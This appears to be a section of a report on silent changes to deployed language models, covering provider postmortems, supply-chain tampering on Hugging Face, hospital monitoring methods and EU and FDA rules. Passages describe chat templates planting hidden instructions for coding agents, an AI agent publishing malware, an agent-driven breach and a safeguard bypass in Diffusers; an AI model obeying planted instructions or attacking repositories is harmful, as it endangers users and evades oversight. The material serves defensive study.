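OpenAI began investigating because users found the model overfamiliar and a safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins. No test score had fallen. Counting a particular word was easy once someone suspected it, but a slight preference for one drug over another would be much harder to spot.

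### Faults in the software that runs the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. All were in the system layer, so a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September; Amazon's service still in progress on 17 September | Sonnet 4 |
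| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed work among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A fault that affects few requests can still reach many users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of encountering it at least once. Follow-up messages also tended to return to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more often than average.

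The third fault had been present for months. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had accidentally hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

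Rare faults barely change average accuracy. If misrouting made a request 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, then with 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. The hospital needed about 38,000 questions both before and after an update to detect a one-point drop. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 1.5 million each time to detect a 0.16-point drop.

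### A worse tool built on an unchanged model

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse although the model available through Anthropic's API had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering. It explained this to users in the product, so this was not a silent update. It reversed the change after 34 days because users preferred better answers to faster ones.
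- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it happen on every later turn. The model kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter replies. This made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

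A customer who monitored only the API would have correctly found no change while Claude Code was getting worse. The API could also get worse while Claude Code stayed the same, so a hospital needs to test the product its doctors use.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in resumed conversations, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder for staff to reproduce. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

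Users had complained for weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users still doubted that Anthropic had found every problem, and nobody outside the company could determine whether they were right.

### Altered instructions at xAI

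On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about such things as a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt by someone who had bypassed its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault, which lasted several hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

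Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on 7 July had reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". In the quoted statement, xAI doesn't explain why nobody caught the problem before release.

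The independent AI researcher Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. Anyone relying on the public record to monitor Grok would therefore have missed the change. Willison called for xAI to publish prompts automatically whenever it deploys them.

He also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, since a small change to the instructions does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. The two explanations are compatible, because the old instructions may have triggered the replies while weak safety training made them possible.

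### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In their Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall checked what companies routinely tell the public about their deployed models. The scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change records and testing, with four extra questions for the hosts.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points because two questions about chatbots did not apply to them. Adjusting for this raises the average to 45.0% and puts Cohere slightly ahead of OpenAI.

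| What the public can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A page recording changes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| A map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the provider tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a reply to the tested version | 0 of 9 |

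The change records mostly cover new models and prices. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that three providers describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and in another that four do. Only two providers flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot states which snapshot the chatbot is running.

OpenAI's 40-page safety document for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which snapshot produced them, so they are hard to match to the API snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic is the only provider that names the tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

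Even a precise model name would not confirm which model is running, because the provider supplies the name and customers cannot verify it. Replicate, a hosting service, goes further than the other hosts by identifying each deployed version with a hash. Customers can request the same hash later, but they still have to trust Replicate to run the matching file. Hardware attestation would reduce the need for that trust.

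Companies can also limit outside testing through their terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions at six of the nine providers, though that number depends on interpretation. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking outright, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products that might cover it.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had been treated alike, but did not score the providers again. No measure therefore exists of how often two raters would disagree, and gaps of a point or two between companies mean little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples, and a single one would have disproved the finding. A zero shows a lack of public evidence, but it does not show that a company changes its models carelessly.

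One proposal calls for disclosure or new tests after a large change in ability or refusals, a measurable shift in replies to a fixed set of prompts, or any change to components such as the system prompt. The last rule would have covered the instruction that made Claude Code worse, even though Anthropic's tests had found no harm. It would have helped less with the compiler fault of 2025, because Anthropic did not know it had exposed the fault. Providers therefore also need tests that can find changes they don't know about.

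### Tampered files in public repositories

A hospital that downloads a model avoids silent updates, but the model files can carry ordinary malicious software, as well as backdoors in the weights.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Some downloaders may never have run the files.

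One source hid a program for controlling Windows computers inside two models advertised as uncensored. It later altered their chat templates so that the models would prompt users to start the program. The other used templates to give coding agents hidden instructions. Neither method required changing the weights, so a model's ancestry and benchmark scores could look normal.

Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but this is a minimum because the scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for, and only in models still online that day. Düzgün also makes the open-source tool that detects these files, which is a reason to want a second scan by someone else.

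Two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from another campaign. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, an investigation by the security company JFrog. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had published a supposed derivative of Llama 3.2 that contained password-stealing software and no usable weights. The agent tested the software on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. JFrog found no evidence of an outside victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

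The first fake model had several ways to run its malicious code, one of which worked only if the user allowed the repository to run its own code. Software can block such code, but the block may be faulty. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three serious flaws in Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so malicious code could get past the check. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026, six weeks after the security company Zafran reported the first two.

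Mascellino's article also links to a May 2026 report about a malicious repository with a name resembling OpenAI's. A customer who already knew OpenAI's signing identity could have rejected the fake. A familiar account name is weaker protection, because if a site let someone else take over a deleted account's name, software that requested models by name could fetch the new owner's files.

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that the company had confirmed an AI agent powered the attack. OpenAI then said that its own models were responsible. Mascellino reports more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend, through the systems that process datasets. According to a security specialist he cites, software that monitors the company's systems for unusual behaviour caught the attack. He mentions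 no altered model files, but an intruder with enough access could replace a file after its publisher had uploaded it.

Different checks would have worked in each case:

| Case | A check that could catch it | A check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Five models in the November scan | Inspecting the whole file and its chat template | Ancestry tests on the weights |
| The AI agent's fake models | Blocking all code supplied with a model, including code in its weight files and chat template | The repository's own malware scan |
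| The imitation of OpenAI | Requiring a signature from OpenAI's known identity | A hash published by the impostor |
| A name with a new owner | A hash saved from the original model | Checking the account name |
| The breach of Hugging Face | Monitoring for unusual activity; for altered files, a signature made before upload | A signature the site adds itself |

### What the public record leaves out

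Published cases show that these failures happen and how, but not how often. Almost all of the providers' accounts concern faults that users or staff noticed in the replies, such as mentions of goblins, Thai characters in English text and praise for Hitler. A less obvious fault, such as a small loss of accuracy on Finnish patient records, would probably go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

The number of reports also depends on how open a company is, so counting them would unfairly penalise more open companies. Anthropic published two detailed accounts within eight months, and wrote in the first that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure. A company that has published none may run a more reliable service or may disclose less.

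Chauvin and colleagues monitored services from outside and found 37 suspected changes. They could calculate a rate because they knew how long they had watched each service, but no provider confirmed a cause. To combine this kind of evidence with incident reports, researchers would need the providers' full records of changes, including those that seemed harmless.

Even cases that become public can take a long time to come out. Customers learned the causes of Anthropic's 2025 faults six weeks after the first one began. Until then, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had carried only brief notices. When OpenAI reported a problem with GPT-6.1 Sol on 27 October 2026, its first notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. It also left unclear whether the model was giving worse answers or just responding slowly.

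Providers disclose some incidents long after they happen. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of model misbehaviour from between October 2025 and August 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. None involved drift, but a count of public cases that summer would have missed all six.

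## Monitoring systems after deployment, and the rules that require them

When Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025, its customers waited six weeks for an explanation. A hospital that monitors its own chatbot can detect a problem much sooner, though it may still have to wait to learn the cause.

### A monitor for the hospital

Suppose the hospital has put M42's model into service. A working monitor would need seven steps:

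1. Fix a baseline. Before launch, staff save the model's hash or snapshot name, the system prompt and the settings. They also save several replies to each of 100 test questions, and record how much the number of wrong answers varies from day to day.
2. Repeat the questions on a schedule, through the same product that the doctors use.
3. Compare the questions that doctors ask now with those they asked at launch.
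4. Measure outcomes. Clinicians mark a random sample of real answers, and the software counts how often doctors correct or discard a reply.
5. Decide in advance what counts as an alarm and who receives it.
6. Investigate. Staff put the test questions to a saved copy of the model. If the copy does as well as before and the live service does worse, the service has changed. If both do worse, the fault may lie in the test or the marking. If both do as well as before but outcomes have worsened, the inputs are the likelier cause.
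7. Roll back to the last version that passed, including its prompt and settings, or switch the chatbot off. With a hosted model, this works only while the provider still offers the old snapshot.

For the third step, staff could sort questions by subject and use a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the number of questions on subject i this week, and Eᵢ is the number expected from the baseline. Suppose that at launch 50% of questions were about medication, 30% about test results and 20% about discharge. Of this week's 1,000 questions, 450 are about medication, 300 about test results and 250 about discharge. Then χ² is 2,500/500 + 0 + 2,500/200, or 17.5, and the p-value is about 0.00016. The mix of questions has almost certainly changed, but the chatbot may answer the new mix just as well. With enough questions, even a trivial shift gives a tiny p-value, so the alarm rule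 should also require a minimum change in the mix.

For the repeated test questions, a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect a small, lasting decline that no single day would reveal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is the number of wrong answers on day t, μ is the usual number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half of the rise that matters. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose the chatbot usually gets 10 of the 100 questions wrong and the hospital wants to catch a rise to 14, so k is 2. It sets h at 12. If the next six days bring 13, 15, 12, 16, 14 and 15 wrong answers, S goes 1, 4, 4, 8, 10, 13 and raises the alarm on the sixth day. A separate test each day with a 1% false-alarm rate would have needed 18 wrong answers on one day, so it would have missed the decline.

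If every answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, this chart would raise a false alarm roughly once every two years and take about a week to detect a rise to 14%. A model gets most questions reliably right or reliably wrong, so error counts from a fixed set of questions usually vary less than independence would imply, and false alarms should be rarer.

### Counting false alarms

The low-cost change tests described earlier can be run hourly, but frequent testing produces frequent false alarms. One hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year (24 × 365 × 0.01). A hospital that ran 20 such tests would get about 1,750 a year, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

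Requiring several alarms in a row cuts the number sharply. The delays in this table assume that the test has a 50% chance of detecting a real change each hour:

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Average hours to detect a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 88 | 2 |
| Two in a row | 0.9 | 6 |
| Three in a row | 0.009 | 14 |

Waiting four more hours to avoid 87 false alarms is worthwhile for a chatbot, but perhaps not for a system that controls a drug pump.

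These figures also assume that false alarms are independent from one hour to the next, which is often untrue. A busy server can disturb replies for a whole afternoon. If each false alarm had a 30% chance of being followed by another an hour later, the rule of two in a row would give about 26 false alarms a year, not 0.9. Overlapping samples cause the same problem, since a monitor that compares the last ten hours with a baseline reuses nine of those hours in its next test. An unlucky baseline is worse because it biases every later comparison in the same direction. The hospital can measure these effects by running the monitor for a few weeks on a saved copy that it knows has not changed.

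### Testing an update before adopting it

A monitor raises the alarm only after doctors have started using a changed model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes testing updates first. The customer writes a "production contract", which sets measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. Test prompts are grouped by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and a "compatibility gate" holds back any update that misses a requirement in any group, even if its average score is high. In the paper's example for a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every structured reply must have the right format, and no code may break a security rule.

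The only test of the proposal so far is the paper's own, which was done by hand. It ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. Database and login functions stayed stable between models, while tasks with a strict output format often broke. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python. The paper gives no pass rates, so it offers little support for the claim that tests by category catch what an overall score would miss.

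Chishti and colleagues also report that a function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Chance could also explain this result. If the model made that mistake 10% of the time, there would be about a 24% chance of five clean runs followed by at least one failure in the next five.

They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A strict gate can block a model that has not changed. If a model formats 99% of its replies correctly, a gate that requires 50 correct replies out of 50 will reject it about 40% of the time. A short test can also be too lenient, since a model that fails 11% of the time would still pass all 25 prompts in a test about once in 20 attempts.

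A gate also works only if the hospital can delay the new version. A hospital that uses a fixed snapshot can test the next one before switching. If it uses an alias, or if the provider changes the software around a snapshot, the new version is already live by the time anyone tests it, so the gate works only as a monitor.

Researchers face the same problem when they publish results from a hosted model. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, require a small set of test prompts, a record of the version used and a script for repeating the test later.

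### Failures that raise no alarm

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. She also asks how people found out about each failure, and calls it silent if no monitor raised an alarm and people learned of it only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

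A failure can go undetected for two reasons. Sometimes a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it, as when a company never measures the length of its chatbot's replies. In other cases, no available signal separates failure from normal operation, so the company needs a new kind of measurement, such as expert review. It helps a hospital to know which problem it has because only the first has a cheap solution.

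Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent. She took the incidents mainly from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, so they lean towards serious harm, and the 53% does not estimate how often failures go unnoticed in general. Five of the 19 belong to the evaluation class, which is silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Only four of the 36 incidents involved model drift, and two of those were silent. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software.

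A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into classes and agreed with Bajaj every time. The paper reports no such check on which failures were silent, the judgement behind the 53%. (A further 14 incidents in her dataset are composites that she wrote herself, and she leaves them out of that figure.)

Bajaj also proposes a "failure budget", which caps the number of failures per 1,000 requests after weighting them by severity. She sets the budget for medical triage at one. She illustrates the method with invented cases and has not tested it in service. In one case, five weighted failures in 100,000 requests use 5% of a budget of one per 1,000, but her table wrongly gives 50% and a warning. Even a correct calculation counts only the failures that somebody notices. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would have to check about 3,000 answers and find nothing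 wrong.

### What hospitals have found

The evidence about monitoring is better in medicine than in most fields, because hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients. Most of this evidence concerns models that use patient records to predict risks, and it may not apply to chatbots.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, largely because kidney injury had become less common. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this, because the AUC measures only ranking, and doubling every patient's predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. The study used old records and did not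 test live monitoring.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the alert's false alarms to changes in the patient population during the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that hospitals need watchful clinicians and technical oversight to catch such shifts.

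Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the same alert in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Counting alerts would have been enough to trigger an investigation, but not to show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because Covid patients were often very ill.

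The sepsis model's bigger problem was that it was already inaccurate before the pandemic, which no drift monitor would have caught. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from that period. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A hospital that took its baseline from the live system would have recorded this performance as normal, so hospitals need to check the baseline against real outcomes.

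Input checks and outcome checks can also disagree. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, looked for the arrival of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. They found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted, and that the results of drift tests depended heavily on the number of images and the kinds of patient. None of these studies compares hospitals with and without monitoring, so they cannot show how much harm monitoring prevents.

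### Where the 91% figure comes from

In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. This appears to be the source of the popular claim that 91% of deployed language models drift, but the paper did not study language models.

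The finding is about input drift and does not come from a survey of products in use, so it does not show how often providers alter hosted chatbots. The outside measurements of hosted services are a better source on that question.

### The European Union's monitoring rules

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, normally the company that puts it on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A company or public body that uses the system has a lighter duty to watch how it operates. A hospital that builds its own chatbot from M42's model could count as the provider.

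Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on its purpose. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, and AI in a device that needs outside approval generally counts as high-risk. A tool that only tidies the style of letters is probably not high-risk.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the main requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary, according to the preamble, and the regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

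The starting date for monitoring itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. That date is defensible because the amendment postpones three sections of the Act, none of which contains the monitoring duty. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section, and it is hard to see how a duty on high-risk systems can bind anyone before those rules apply. A device maker that wants to be safe could start monitoring now.

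Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) words this condition as "substantially modified", while the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs". Neither phrase makes clear whether a new base model or a rewritten system prompt would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

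Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Llama. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission beginning a year later. Providers must keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on their models, but this does not require them to announce every change in a model's behaviour to the public.

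A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 offers companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, commits signatories to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

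### The one-third threshold

Under European Commission guidelines (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it expects few current modifications to reach that level (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

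When the original figure is unknown, the modifier uses a fixed number of calculations instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this number is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

M42's fine-tuning was far below the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, and M42 kept the same eight billion weights. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so M42 would have reached the threshold at about 5 trillion. It used 1.4 billion, which is about 0.01% of the original number, and would have needed some 3,600 times as many.

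Training that uses far less compute than the one-third threshold can change a model's safety behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, a few thousand examples were sometimes enough, and the 100-model study found large safety changes in ordinary derivatives too. Compute is therefore a poor measure of whether a modified model is still safe. Several companies modifying a model in turn could also exceed the threshold together without any one of them exceeding it alone.

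There is still a good case for a simple compute threshold. A company can calculate its compute before training starts and know which rules will apply. A test based on behaviour would come after training. Safety scores can vary with the random seed alone, so two companies that did identical work could end up with different legal duties. Regulators also could not examine every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the related compute test for what counts as a general-purpose model as easy for companies to assess.

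A provider's duties are also largely documentation and copyright compliance, which would do little to restore a model's lost refusals. Falling below the threshold does not exempt anyone from the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a balance between innovation and regulation, since otherwise every small adaptation could create a new regulated model.

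On balance, the threshold is reasonable for deciding who must document a model, but falling below it is no reason to skip safety tests. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. This would catch more of the dangerous small changes but lose some of the certainty that a numerical threshold provides.

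### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for future changes. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers software with AI functions. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

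This is close to the update gate that Chishti and colleagues propose, except that a regulator reviews the tests beforehand. It suits a company that retrains its own model every year. A manufacturer whose device depends on another company's hosted model cannot plan for changes it doesn't choose or hear about, so it would need a fixed snapshot of the model or its own copy of the weights.

The guidance makes recommendations and provides no evidence that devices with such plans perform better. A companion document, on managing AI devices throughout their working life, was still a draft when the FDA put it on the "B-list" of its agenda for final guidance. Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (April 2026) still treated documents from late 2024 and early 2025 as the culmination of the FDA's approach "at least for now".

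### No agreed standard for monitoring

None of these rules gives the hospital a tested monitor to copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for common practice by holding three workshops in 2025 and reviewing 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report on this work, sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. The report describes the field's difficulties and imposes no requirements.

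Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another did not know the plan for responding when a monitor detected an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also found obstacles that a standard alone would not remove. The right measures depend on the use, so a hospital would learn little from a test for a coding assistant. Reading real conversations can reveal failures that test questions miss, but it exposes private information, which is especially sensitive in a hospital's logs.
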